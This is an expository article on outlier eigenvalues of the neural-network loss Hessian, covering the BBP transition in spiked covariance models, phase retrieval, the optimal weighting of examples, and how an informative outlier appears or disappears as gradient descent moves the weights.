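# Outlier eigenvalues of the loss Hessian as signals of phase transitions in neural-network learning

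## The Hessian spectrum, its outliers and what a phase transition in learning is

The Hessian of a neural network's loss is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the loss curves along particular directions in weight space. In most trained networks, the great majority of these eigenvalues cluster near zero, in a group called the bulk, while a few lie apart as outliers. For some simplified learning problems, theory predicts, with support from simulations, that an eigenvalue leaves the bulk once there is enough data for gradient descent to find a direction hidden in it, so in these problems the outlier signals a phase transition in learning.

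### The loss and its curvature

A network turns an input x into an output f(x; w), where w is the list of its p weights. Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, the training loss is the average

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; w)),

where ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared difference. The gradient ∇L is the vector of first derivatives. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step the opposite way. The loss Hessian H has the second derivative ∂²L/∂wⱼ∂wₖ in row j and column k. For a short step of length s along a unit vector v,

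L(w + sv) ≈ L(w) + s (v·∇L) + ½ s² (vᵀHv).

If v is an eigenvector of H, so that Hv = λv, the last term equals ½λs². The eigenvalue λ is therefore the curvature of the loss along v. The loss curves upward along v if λ is positive, downward if λ is negative, and, to second order, not at all if λ is zero.

A network with two weights and output w₁w₂ illustrates this. For a single training example with target 1, let the loss be ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The gradient is (w₁w₂ − 1) times the vector (w₂, w₁), and the Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 2w₁w₂ − 1 in the two other places. At the origin the gradient is zero, so a run that started exactly there would never move, but the Hessian has eigenvalues −1 and +1. The eigenvector for −1 is (1, 1)/√2, and a step of length s along it lowers the loss from ½ to about ½ − ½s². The same direction leads straight to a solution at (1, 1), where the loss is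 zero. The eigenvector for +1 is (1, −1)/√2, and the loss rises along it. If a run starts slightly off the origin, its component along the first eigenvector grows exponentially and its component along the second shrinks.

At the solution (1, 1) the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which one weight grows while the other shrinks, leaving their product unchanged to first order.

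### Which part of the Hessian can be negative

Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into two sums. For a network with one output, fᵢ on example i, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, write the split as

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ″(fᵢ) ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(fᵢ) ∇²fᵢ,

with the derivatives of ℓ taken in the network's output. The first sum is the Gauss–Newton part, and it involves only first derivatives of the outputs. The usual losses are convex in the output, which makes ℓ″ zero or positive, and the first sum then has no negative eigenvalues. The second sum multiplies the curvature of the network's own output by ℓ′, which for the squared loss is proportional to the error that remains on each example. Negative curvature can come only from there. (With several outputs, the second sum runs over the outputs as well.)

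In the two-weight network, the Gauss–Newton part is zero at the origin, and the error of −1 produces the downward direction. At the solution the error is zero, so only the Gauss–Newton part remains. More generally, under squared loss, the Hessian of a network that fits every training example exactly has no negative eigenvalues, so a negative outlier can exist only while some training error remains.

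### Bulk and outliers

The picture of a bulk with a few outliers goes back to exact computations on very small networks in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016). In the simplest experiment, the data were two Gaussian clouds of points in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). After training, two eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest. Enlarging the network from 18 to 434 weights only added eigenvalues near zero, whereas widening the clouds until they overlapped made the top two eigenvalues grow. They concluded that the bulk depends on the architecture and the outliers on the data.

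The 2017 study extended this to between 2 and 50 clusters in 100 dimensions, and in its main figure the number of large eigenvalues equals the number of classes. However, the number of outliers can depend on the cutoff rule, so it means little unless the rule is also given. In the study's appendix, for one network with five classes and the smooth tanh activation, a cutoff at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gave two outliers, while a cutoff at the largest ratio gave 17.

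The basic pattern has held up. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reviews reports of it across many architectures and finds it in regression too, where there are no classes. The explanation for the pattern is less settled. With one output, n examples and p weights, the Gauss–Newton part has rank at most n, so it has at least p − n zero eigenvalues when p > n. But Arjevani points out that many eigenvalues remain near zero even when the examples far outnumber the weights, which the rank argument doesn't explain. Arjevani attributes the clusters of eigenvalues to nearby, highly symmetric configurations whose symmetry the actual network slightly breaks.

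The most important quantity for a theory of outliers is the bulk edge, where the dense mass of eigenvalues ends. An outlier is an eigenvalue beyond that edge, separated from it by a gap that persists as the problem size grows. Outliers can lie at either end of the spectrum, and those at the top are relevant to different questions from those at the bottom.

A negative outlier lies below the bulk and below zero. The loss curves downward along its eigenvector, so a run that has stalled on a plateau can leave in that direction. Montanari and Wang (2026) analyse two-layer networks in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. In these networks, given enough data, the outlier's eigenvector correlates with directions the weights have not yet learned, so it can show where training may go next.

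A positive outlier is an eigenvalue above the bulk, and it corresponds to a direction in which the loss curves upward unusually steeply. Researchers have mostly studied positive outliers as signs of structure that the network already responds to. In *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) studied two tasks of classifying points from Gaussian clusters. They proved that the weights and the outlier eigenvectors come to lie in nearly the same low-dimensional subspace. In one of the tasks, this happens even in runs that end at a poor classifier, though with fewer outliers. A positive outlier alone is therefore not evidence that a network has learned its task.

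### Phase retrieval

Much of the exact theory concerns phase retrieval, a problem that arises in imaging because detectors record a wave's intensity but not its phase. Each input x is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the target is y = (w\*·x)², the squared projection of x on a hidden unit vector w\*. (Some papers use the absolute value |w\*·x|, which carries the same information.) The learner must find w\* from n pairs (x, y). It can do so by gradient descent on a unit vector w, with (w·x)² as its prediction and ¼(y − (w·x)²)² as the loss on each example.

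The natural measure of progress is the overlap m = w·w\*, the cosine of the angle between the guess and the hidden vector. An overlap of 1 or −1 is a perfect answer, since w\* and −w\* produce identical targets. An overlap of zero means the guess carries no information about w\*.

That sign symmetry makes the problem hard to start. With unlimited data the loss depends on w only through m, and a short calculation with Gaussian moments shows that it equals 1 − m². Its slope in m is −2m, which is zero at m = 0. A different smooth loss would not help, because any smooth function that takes the same value at m and −m has zero slope at m = 0. A random start has m close to zero, because two random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath,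 2020) calls the region around m = 0 the equator and classifies problems by the order of the first nonzero derivative of the unlimited-data loss at m = 0. For phase retrieval that order is two.

The cancellation is also visible in the data. In phase retrieval the inputs x and −x are equally likely and have the same y, so the average of T(y)x over the examples tends to zero for any function T. If the target were w\*·x instead, the average of yx would already point towards w\*.

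With finite data, the gradient need not be small, but most of it points in directions other than the hidden vector's. Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, held simulated runs at the equator and found that the gradient's component along the hidden vector was smaller than the whole gradient by a factor of √d.

This leaves the curvature of 1 − m², which at the equator is −2 towards w\* and −w\* and zero in every other direction along the sphere of unit vectors. With unlimited data, the Hessian on that sphere therefore has a single nonzero eigenvalue, with eigenvector w\*. A finite sample adds noise, which spreads the zero eigenvalues into a bulk. The informative eigenvalue stays outside the bulk only if the number of examples per dimension exceeds a threshold, which random-matrix theorists call the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition. If the direction of negative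 curvature exists and persists during training, the overlap grows roughly as e^(ct)/√d, where t is training time and c depends on the curvature, so it takes a time of order log d to become appreciable.

With the plain squared loss, the bulk has no fixed edge, because the second derivative of each example's loss with respect to w·x is 3(w·x)² − y, which has no upper or lower limit. Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, show a phase-retrieval spectrum with 800 dimensions and 6,000 examples in which one eigenvalue looks isolated. By their analysis, this is an effect of the small problem size, and the bulk would absorb the eigenvalue in a larger problem. The definition of an outlier therefore requires the gap to persist as the problem grows. Bonnaire and colleagues restore a hard lower edge by dividing each example's loss by a constant plus the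 target y.

### Two meanings of "phase transition"

Let δ = n/d be the sample ratio, the number of training examples per input dimension. A method achieves weak recovery if its overlap with the hidden direction, up to sign, stays above some fixed positive number as d grows. In phase retrieval, weak recovery is impossible when δ is below ½, and a well-chosen spectral method achieves it when δ is above ½. Gradient descent from a random start needs a considerably larger δ. Montanari and Wang predict a threshold near 6.0 for a network with a single neuron. A phase transition in this sense is a sharp change in the outcome of learning as δ crosses a threshold.

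*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the vocabulary of physics for learning problems. In these terms, δ is the control parameter and the overlap is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes one regime from the other. Strictly, the transition exists only in the limit where n and d go to infinity together at a fixed ratio. At any finite size, the outcome varies smoothly with δ, and the distinction between zero and nonzero overlap is blurred because a random guess in 100 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.1.

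Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, simulated phase retrieval with d between 512 and 8,192. They computed the overlap between the lowest Hessian eigenvector and the hidden vector when the training loss reached its plateau. This overlap's run-to-run fluctuations peaked near the transition, and the peak was higher for larger d, as expected of a real transition. The peak's position also moved with d, so a threshold measured at one size is likely to be both rounded and displaced.

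"Phase transition" also commonly refers to an abrupt change during a single run on fixed data, rather than a change as δ varies. Examples are a sudden drop in the loss after a plateau, and grokking, where a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training examples. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two kinds of transition in a small autoencoder, comparing sudden drops in the loss during training with jumps in the Bayesian posterior (the distribution over weights given the data) as the sample grows. They hypothesize that a jump in the posterior underlies each drop in the loss.

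An abrupt curve is weak evidence of a threshold. An overlap that grows as e^(ct)/√d is too small to see for most of the run and then shoots up, even though its exponential growth rate c stays constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, therefore reserves the term "phase transition" for cases with a measurable order parameter that changes more sharply as width, data or compute grows. It adds that the order parameter is most convincing when it is not the metric one wants to explain.

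Even a true transition need not be visible in the curvature. Lavie and colleagues describe the simplest case with an effective loss

S(m) = ½rm² + ¼um⁴, with u > 0,

in which a sign symmetry like that of phase retrieval rules out odd powers of m. While r is positive the minimum is at m = 0. When more data push r below zero, that point becomes unstable and two new minima appear at ±√(−r/u). The curvature at m = 0 is r itself, so it shrinks to zero as the transition approaches and gives advance notice. In a first-order transition, by contrast, a second minimum some distance away becomes the lower of the two while the old one is still stable, and the curvature at the old minimum gives no such warning. Their theory has both kinds in one task, copying the previous token of a sequence. With linear attention the model starts to use its context through a continuous transition, while with the softmax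 attention of ordinary transformers the solution jumps at about 300 training sequences. S is a function of the order parameter and not the training loss, but the same limit applies to the Hessian: a negative outlier can signal only those transitions in which the current state loses its stability.

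## Computing the threshold at which an eigenvalue leaves the bulk

When a model's output depends on the input only through w·x, as in phase retrieval, its loss Hessian is a weighted average over the training examples:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The weight gᵢ is the second derivative of the loss on example i with respect to w·xᵢ. Each example contributes curvature only along its own input vector. For a w chosen independently of the data, random-matrix theory gives the bulk edge, the position of the outlier and the sample ratio δ at which the outlier appears. Training makes w depend on the examples, so the Hessian then requires a more careful analysis that builds on this simpler case.

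### The spiked covariance matrix

If every gᵢ equals 1, H is the sample covariance matrix of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian, with variance 1 + s along a hidden unit vector and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to it. This is the spiked covariance model. According to *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017), Johnstone introduced the model, and later work on complex Gaussian data showed that the form of the largest eigenvalue's distribution depends on the size of the spike. The BBP transition is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who did that later work.

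Write γ for d/n, the reciprocal of δ. As d and n grow with γ fixed, an eigenvalue leaves the bulk if s is greater than √γ, and the limits are

- bulk edge: (1 + √γ)²
- outlier: (1 + s)(1 + γ/s)
- squared overlap with the hidden vector: (1 − γ/s²)/(1 + γ/s).

If s is √γ or less, the largest eigenvalue converges to the bulk edge, as it would with no signal, and the squared overlap converges to zero. Above the threshold, each s corresponds to exactly one outlier position, as *Optimal Covariance Estimation for Condition Number Loss in the Spiked Model* (2018) points out, so one can compute the signal strength from a measured outlier.

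With four examples per dimension, for instance, γ is ¼, the bulk ends at 2.25 and the threshold is s = 0.5. A signal with s = 1 produces an outlier at 2.5 with a squared overlap of 0.6. The variance along the hidden direction is 2, which is below the bulk edge, so noise must raise the eigenvalue above that variance.

To see how, take the hidden direction as the first coordinate, a split that Lu and Li also use in the proof discussed below. The top left corner of the matrix then holds the variance along the hidden direction, about 1 + s. The remaining rows and columns form a covariance matrix of pure noise, and a thin strip of chance correlations connects the two. An eigenvector that leans towards the hidden direction can pick up extra variance from this strip by tilting slightly into the noise. Any eigenvalue λ above the noise edge must therefore satisfy

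λ = (1 + s)(1 + b(λ)),

where b(λ) is the boost from the chance correlations. The boost is largest at the edge, where it equals √γ, and it shrinks as λ moves away. So at the edge the right-hand side is (1 + s)(1 + √γ) and the left-hand side is (1 + √γ)². Further out, the left side rises and the right side falls. A solution beyond the edge exists only if the right side starts out larger, which means s > √γ. With a weaker signal, the noise already contains directions of larger sample variance than the hidden direction can reach, even with the largest possible boost. There are many such directions, and the top eigenvector points along one of them.

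Just past the threshold, the outlier lies close to the edge of the bulk. The gap between them is (s − √γ)²/s, which near the threshold grows only quadratically in s − √γ, while the squared overlap grows linearly. Even far above the threshold, the eigenvector is an imperfect estimate of the hidden vector, and the angle between them goes to zero only if s grows without limit.

### A phase-retrieval Hessian worked by hand

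With the plain squared loss of phase retrieval, each example has weight 3(w·x)² − y in the Hessian. If we drop the requirement that w have unit length, we can take the Hessian at w = 0, where the gradient vanishes. The weight is then −y, which has no lower limit, so the bulk would have no fixed edge. We give the bulk a fixed edge by replacing each target with 1 if y exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise. The weight becomes −1 for examples with y > 1 and 0 for the rest.

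Since y is the square of a standard Gaussian number, the fraction of examples kept is the probability that such a number exceeds 1 in absolute value, which is 0.317. The selection does nothing to directions at right angles to w\*, where the kept inputs still have variance 1. Along w\* it favours large projections, and the mean square there rises to 2.525. The Hessian is therefore −0.317 times a spiked covariance matrix with s = 1.525, built from 0.317n examples, so that its ratio of dimensions to examples is 3.15/δ. (The projections of the kept inputs on w\* are far from Gaussian, but only their mean square matters.) The condition s² > 3.15/δ becomes

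δ > 3.15/1.525² ≈ 1.35.

The minus sign flips the spectrum, so the outlier is negative and appears at the bottom. The other formulas give the following values.

| δ | Lower bulk edge | Outlier | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.44 | none | 0 |
| 3 | −1.30 | −1.35 | 0.32 |
| 10 | −0.77 | −0.97 | 0.72 |
| 30 | −0.56 | −0.86 | 0.89 |
| unlimited | −0.32 | −0.80 | 1 |

The most negative eigenvalue in the table occurs at δ = 1, where the spectrum is least informative. The loss curves down steeply in some directions there, but those directions come from random variation in the sample. As data accumulate, the outlier eigenvalue becomes less negative while its eigenvector becomes more accurate, because the edge of the bulk rises faster than the outlier does. Anyone who tracks only the lowest eigenvalue, without the edge, would wrongly conclude that the spectrum becomes less informative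 with more data.

In *Phase Transitions of Spectral Initialization for High-Dimensional Nonconvex Estimation*, Lu and Li (2017) derive closed-form expressions for all weights that take only the values 0 and 1. The table agrees with these expressions once the sign is reversed. Lu and Li also simulated phase retrieval in 4,096 dimensions with a cutoff of 1.5 instead of 1, and the overlaps, averaged over 16 trials, matched the formulas closely.

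### The bulk and outlier equations for general weights

With weights that take many values, the bulk usually has no closed formula, but a single equation determines it. For a number z outside the bulk, let G be the average of 1/(z − λⱼ) over all eigenvalues λⱼ of H. (Up to a sign, this is what random-matrix theorists call the Stieltjes transform.) If the inputs are standard Gaussian, then in the limit of large n and d

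z = 1/G + E[g/(1 − γgG)],

where E is the average over examples. This is the generalized Marchenko–Pastur equation, and Liao and Mahoney prove a version that also allows correlated inputs. The fraction inside the average has a simple origin. Each example is part of the matrix whose curvature it helps to measure, and this feedback changes its weight from g to an effective weight g/(1 − γgG).

We find a bulk edge by treating z as a function of G. Far outside the spectrum, G is close to zero. As G moves away from zero, z approaches the bulk until it turns back at a point where dz/dG = 0. The value of z there is normally the edge. Positive values of G lead to the upper edge and negative values to the lower one. Setting every g to 1 gives (1 + √γ)² again for the upper edge.

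The outlier requires one more average. Let t = w\*·x be the projection of an input on the hidden direction. An example contributes curvature along w\* in proportion to t², and the outlier lies at the z that solves

z = E[gt²/(1 − γgG)],

with G tied to z by the bulk equation. The squared overlap of its eigenvector with w\* is 1/(1 − R′(z)), where R′ is the derivative of the right-hand side with respect to z.

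With unlimited data, γ is zero, the bulk shrinks to the single point E[g], and the outlier sits at E[gt²]. An outlier can therefore separate in this limit only if the weights are correlated with t². Lu and Li mention the case where y is only the sign of t. Any weight computed from y is then uncorrelated with t², so no amount of data will bring an eigenvalue out of the bulk.

The BBP threshold is the sample ratio at which the outlier meets the edge. Two conditions must hold there for the same G, and they look simplest in terms of the quantity u = γgG/(1 − γgG):

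- the edge condition: E[u²] = 1/δ
- the outlier condition: E[u(t² − 1)] = 1/δ.

An outlier exists if E[u(t² − 1)] is greater than 1/δ at the value of G that satisfies the edge condition. For the Hessian worked out by hand, u takes a single value on the kept examples and is zero on the rest. The average of t² − 1 over all examples, with the discarded ones counted as zero, is 0.484. Setting E[u(t² − 1)] equal to 1/δ and using the edge condition to eliminate u gives δ = 0.317/0.484², or 1.35 as before.

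The two conditions may have more than one solution. Lu and Li constructed an example in which the weights take three possible values. The top eigenvector correlates with the hidden direction when δ is between about 3,630 and 9,630, loses the correlation with more data, and regains it permanently only when δ exceeds about 209,000. They describe the example as purely theoretical, and most of the models they studied had a single threshold. Still, one has to find every solution before concluding that more data will only help.

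An outlier need not come from the hidden direction. Liao and Mahoney's general theorem allows for outliers due to w\*, the model's own weights w, and the mean of the inputs. In logistic regression at w = 0, every example has weight ¼ whatever its label, so the Hessian does not depend on the labels. If the inputs have a nonzero mean, the Hessian has an outlier that follows the spiked covariance formulas, with s equal to the squared length of the mean and all eigenvalues multiplied by ¼.

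They also give an example with neither a data mean nor a hidden direction, so the labels are coin flips. The logistic loss curves most where w·x is near zero and very little where |w·x| is large, so the curvature is lower along w than in other directions. With 800 dimensions and 8,000 examples, an eigenvalue drops below the bulk once w is long enough, and its eigenvector aligns with w. The eigenvalue stays positive because the logistic loss is convex. As w grows longer still, the gap closes again while the alignment continues to improve. The width of a gap is therefore an unreliable guide to how much information an eigenvector carries, and that information may concern only the weights already in the model.

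### Which weights give the lowest threshold

With a cutoff at 1, an eigenvalue of the Hessian leaves the bulk only when δ exceeds 1.35, although weak recovery in phase retrieval is possible from δ = ½. The difference comes entirely from how the examples are weighted. Raising the cutoff keeps examples with larger projections on w\*, but fewer of them. The threshold is lowest, at about 0.87, when the cutoff is near 2.7.

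Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, found the best possible weights. Their argument needs only the two threshold conditions and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose the weights depend on an example only through its target y. Then one can replace t² in the outlier condition by its average given y, and the inequality gives

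E[u(t² − 1)] ≤ √E[u²] · √I, where I = E[(E[t²|y] − 1)²].

The edge condition sets E[u²] equal to 1/δ, and an outlier exists only if the left-hand side exceeds 1/δ. Both conditions can hold only if δ > 1/I, where I measures how much information the target gives about the size of the projection. In noiseless phase retrieval the target is t², so I is the variance of t², which is 2, and the threshold is ½.

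The inequality becomes an equality when u is proportional to E[t²|y] − 1, which here is y − 1. Solving for the weights gives

g = −T(y), with T(y) = (y − 1)/(y − 1 + √(2δ)).

For very large y, T levels off at 1, so no single example can dominate. For y below 1, T is negative, and when δ is close to ½ it is very large and negative for the smallest targets. A target near zero is informative because it means that w\* is nearly at right angles to that input. A negative weight gives such an example positive curvature in the Hessian, which raises the loss along its input and steers the lowest eigenvector away from it. Earlier methods used only nonnegative weights and looked for information in the large targets. Mondelli and Montanari's proof implies that such weights can never reach the optimal threshold.

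In the worked example with coarse targets, the method uses only whether y exceeds the cutoff of 1. If the examples that the original weighting discarded are given a weight of about +4, and the kept ones −1, then I is 1.08 and the threshold falls from 1.35 to 0.92. Most of this reduction comes from the discarded examples.

Mondelli and Montanari tested their weights on simulated data in 4,096 dimensions and recovered the signal at ratios very close to the predicted threshold. Setting the negative part of T to zero made the results visibly worse. They also tested the weights on a colour photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, with structured measurements like those in diffraction imaging instead of Gaussian inputs. Their weights gave a good estimate with 4 measurements per pixel, while a standard method that discards large targets needed 12 for a similar result. The theory does not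 cover such measurements, but the result suggests that the choice of weights matters beyond the Gaussian case. It is not evidence that the exact threshold also matters there.

For other problems, 1/I can be much larger than the smallest sample ratio at which recovery is possible. Mondelli and Montanari construct a problem in which the average of t² is exactly 1 given any target, so I is zero and the method fails at any sample ratio, although a finite ratio is enough in principle to recover the signal. They also show that below 1/I an iterative method called approximate message passing loses a small initial overlap with the signal, and they conjecture that no efficient algorithm can recover the signal below 1/I.

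The calculations above assume that the weights are bounded on the side where one looks for the outlier. An example with weight g contributes a matrix with one nonzero eigenvalue, g|x|²/n, which is about g/δ because |x|² is close to d. These contributions are therefore bounded if the weights are. With g = −y, however, the largest of n targets grows like 2 log n, so in a large enough problem single examples produce eigenvalues below any fixed level, with eigenvectors along their own inputs. The bulk then has no edge for an informative eigenvalue to cross. In the bulk equation, the denominator 1 − γgG reaches zero for some example however small G is.

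Liao and Mahoney prove that, for inputs of bounded covariance, the limiting spectrum is bounded if and only if the weights are bounded. The choice of loss alone can determine whether they are. On the same classification task, the logistic loss has weights of at most ¼ and a bounded spectrum, while the exponential loss has unbounded weights and an unbounded spectrum. Unbounded weights also caused difficulty in phase retrieval. Lu and Li recount that the first guarantee for the weights T = y required n to be of order d log³ d, and a later improvement reduced this to order d log d. A guarantee with n proportional to d came only with a method that trimmed the large targets.

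### Random initialization and the width of the network

At the start of training, w is random rather than zero, and a network usually has more than one neuron. Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2026), in *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape*, computed the BBP threshold for this case. A "teacher" network with k\* hidden neurons produces the targets, and a "student" with k neurons has to learn them. Each network's output is the average of its neurons' squared projections, so k = k\* = 1 is ordinary phase retrieval. The loss on an example is

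½(y − ŷ)²/(a + y),

where ŷ is the student's output and a is a positive constant. As in the loss of Bonnaire and colleagues, the denominator restores the lower edge.

For a single neuron the weight is 2(3(w·x)² − y)/(a + y). The term with w·x has nothing to do with the teacher, and it acts as noise in the weights. A wider student averages this noise away. As k grows, its initial output settles at 1 for every input, and for a one-neuron teacher the weights become proportional to −(y − 1)/(y + a). These are Mondelli and Montanari's optimal weights with a in place of √(2δ) − 1. In the limit of infinite width (taken after the limit of large d), the threshold is

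δ = k\*(a + 1)/2.

As a goes to zero, this threshold approaches k\*/2, which for one teacher neuron is the smallest ratio at which any method works. The Hessian of a wide network at random initialization is therefore about as informative as a spectral method designed for the problem.

At moderate widths the gain is smaller. With a = 2 and one teacher neuron, Annesi and colleagues' equations give thresholds of 1.69 for one student neuron, 1.61 for two and 1.5 for infinitely many. When a is less than 1, however, a wide but finite student has a slightly lower threshold than an infinitely wide one. A wider teacher makes the task harder. For a single student neuron with a = 0.7, the threshold rose steadily with k\*.

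The constant a also affects whether the transition is continuous. In the spiked covariance model, the overlap grows continuously from zero at the threshold. Here it can jump to a nonzero value, which Annesi and colleagues call a discontinuous BBP transition. With a = 1, the transition is continuous for one student neuron and discontinuous for two. In the limit of infinite width, it is discontinuous for every a. For a given width, the threshold is lowest at the value of a where the transition switches between continuous and discontinuous.

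The jump in overlap follows from the bulk equation. Normally z, as a function of G, has a turning point at the edge, so dz/dG is zero there. Then dG/dz and R′ are infinite, and the formula 1/(1 − R′) gives an overlap of zero. But G also has a limit, set by the most extreme weight, beyond which some denominator 1 − γgG would vanish. If examples with nearly extreme weights are rare enough, G can reach this limit before z reaches a turning point. The edge then lies at the limit, where dG/dz is still finite, and an eigenvector that emerges there has a nonzero overlap from the start. In this model the extreme weight belongs to examples with very large y, which are exponentially rare.

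At a continuous transition, the density of eigenvalues falls to zero like the square root of the distance from the edge of the bulk. At a discontinuous transition, it falls like exp(−A/distance) for some constant A, so there are hardly any eigenvalues near the edge. According to *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026), the outlier's distance from the edge grows linearly past a discontinuous threshold, rather than quadratically as in the spiked model.

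If the bulk has a nearly empty edge, the threshold measured in a finite problem can be too low. With a square-root edge, the gap between the outermost bulk eigenvalue and the theoretical edge is typically at most about d^(−2/3) (0.01 for d = 1,000), up to a constant. With an exponentially thin edge, the gap is of order 1/log d (0.14 for the same d), because the largest target in a sample grows only logarithmically and the extreme weights are missing. The informative eigenvalue can then separate from the bulk well before δ reaches the true threshold. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* estimates how far below the true threshold this happens by dividing the gap by the squared overlap at the transition.

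Annesi and colleagues checked this for k = k\* = 1. For several dimensions and many values of δ, they counted how often the eigenvector with the greatest overlap with the teacher belonged to the lowest eigenvalue. The curves for different dimensions crossed at the predicted threshold where the theory predicts a continuous transition, but clearly below it where the theory predicts a discontinuous one. The eigenvector of an eigenvalue that separates this early does correlate with the teacher. But in a larger problem with the same δ, bulk eigenvalues would fill the gap, so the eigenvalue fails the requirement that the gap persist as the problem grows. They also estimated the ratio below which the eigenvector contains no information at any size, by extrapolating the squared overlap to zero. That ratio fell steadily with the student's width, even where the theoretical threshold rose, so wider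 students appear to have the advantage throughout at practical sizes.

Most of these results are for squared activations. In simulations with three student neurons and one teacher neuron, an informative lowest eigenvector also emerged for sigmoid and tanh activations, but there is no formula yet for the threshold in those cases.

Annesi and colleagues also ran gradient descent for 20,000 steps from random starting points. For both a = 0.1 and a = 2, the students began to do better than chance at sample ratios close to the BBP threshold of the initial Hessian, but this onset moved to larger δ as the dimension increased. They expect the onset to approach a different threshold, at which the curvature becomes informative in the states where training stalls.

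## Following the outlier as gradient descent moves the weights

The BBP threshold at random initialization describes only the start of training. Each example's weight gᵢ depends on the current w, so the bulk edge and the outlier both move during training. An outlier can exist at the first step and vanish before gradient descent has benefited from it, or it can appear only once the loss has almost stopped falling. In phase retrieval, researchers can track the outlier through the whole run, both in theory and in simulation, and the threshold depends heavily on when they compute the Hessian.

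### Stalling in threshold states

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues trained on the plain squared loss with very small steps, keeping w on a sphere. In 16,384 dimensions, runs with δ = 6 stalled at a high loss, while runs with δ = 18 or 24 quickly reached zero loss and found w\*. At δ = 12, the loss stayed almost constant for a long time, then some runs succeeded and others did not.

For comparison, they replaced the targets with random numbers, which left no hidden vector to find. The loss then settled, very slowly, at the level where the ordinary runs had stalled. Descent therefore approaches this level whether or not the data contain a signal. States at this level are called threshold states, a term from the physics of disordered systems, where theory describes them as the most numerous minima of a rugged landscape. The bulk of their Hessian eigenvalues is marginal, meaning its lower edge is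 at zero. Any eigenvalue that separates from the bottom of this bulk is negative, so a BBP transition turns the minimum into a saddle with a downhill direction towards w\*.

For the plain squared loss, the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues has no lower edge at a random w, but it must have one at a minimum. If an example had a very negative weight gᵢ, its term would make the loss curve downward along xᵢ, so w would not be at a minimum. Gradient descent removes these very negative weights by raising (w·x)² on the examples with large targets.

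Sarao Mannelli and colleagues followed the full spectrum in a run with 2,048 dimensions and δ = 10. Apart from a few large eigenvalues, which play no part in the escape, the spectrum moved as one compact group while the loss fell towards the plateau. At about iteration 1,210, as the loss crossed the threshold level, the lowest eigenvalue separated from the rest. The run then left the plateau and converged to w\*.

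They also computed the Hessian at the moment of crossing for many values of δ, in dimensions from 512 to 8,192. Up to a certain δ, the gap between the lowest two eigenvalues was about as small as the gap between the second and the third. Above that value, the first gap grew linearly with δ while the second stayed small. This comparison helps distinguish an outlier from the ordinary spacing of eigenvalues near an edge. The lowest eigenvector's overlap with w\* rose from near zero in the same range of δ, and the fluctuations in this overlap peaked there too.

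To predict the threshold, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues applied the BBP equations to threshold states instead of random ones. These equations depend on the joint distribution of the predictions and the targets. At a random start, w·x and w\*·x are independent Gaussian numbers, but by the time a run stalls, descent has pulled the predictions towards the targets. They estimated the new distribution with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data sets. Their approximation sorts the threshold states into clusters but ignores any finer structure within them. They then required the bulk edge and the outlier to meet at zero, which gave a threshold of δ = 13.8.

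A finite threshold was notable because earlier guarantees for gradient descent from a random start needed n/d to grow with log d. But the value of 13.8 does not match the simulations. If it is right, gradient descent on an infinitely large problem would stay trapped at δ = 10 or 12, yet the run with δ = 10 escaped, as did some of the runs with δ = 12. The approximate distribution and the finite size of the simulations could each explain part of the gap.

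### How descent loses an informative outlier

Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2025), in *The role of the time-dependent Hessian in high-dimensional optimization*, describe a different sequence, in which an informative direction of negative curvature exists at the start and disappears during descent. They use the normalized loss, with a + y in the denominator, so the bulk has a lower edge even at a random w and an outlier can exist from the first step.

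In the 2024 version of the study, with a = 1, the initial Hessian has an informative outlier once δ exceeds 1.13. The threshold states become unstable only with far more data. Bonnaire and his co-authors computed the value of δ at which this happens in two ways. First, they sampled threshold states in simulations, measured the joint distribution of predictions and targets, and put it into the BBP equations, which gave 6.55. The same procedure applied to random states reproduced the exact value of 1.13. Second, they used the replica method with one level of clustering, as Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had done, and obtained 6.9. They expect a finer approximation to close the gap, and they use 6.55.

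For any δ between 1.13 and 6.55, the outlier is present at the start of the descent and absent at the end, so it must rejoin the bulk at some time in between. That time is zero at δ = 1.13 and grows without limit as δ approaches 6.55. At δ ≈ 5.05, the direction of negative curvature towards the hidden vector lasts until t = 3. In an infinitely large problem, the run then ends in a threshold state with zero overlap with the hidden vector, even though the initial Hessian had a direction correlated with it.

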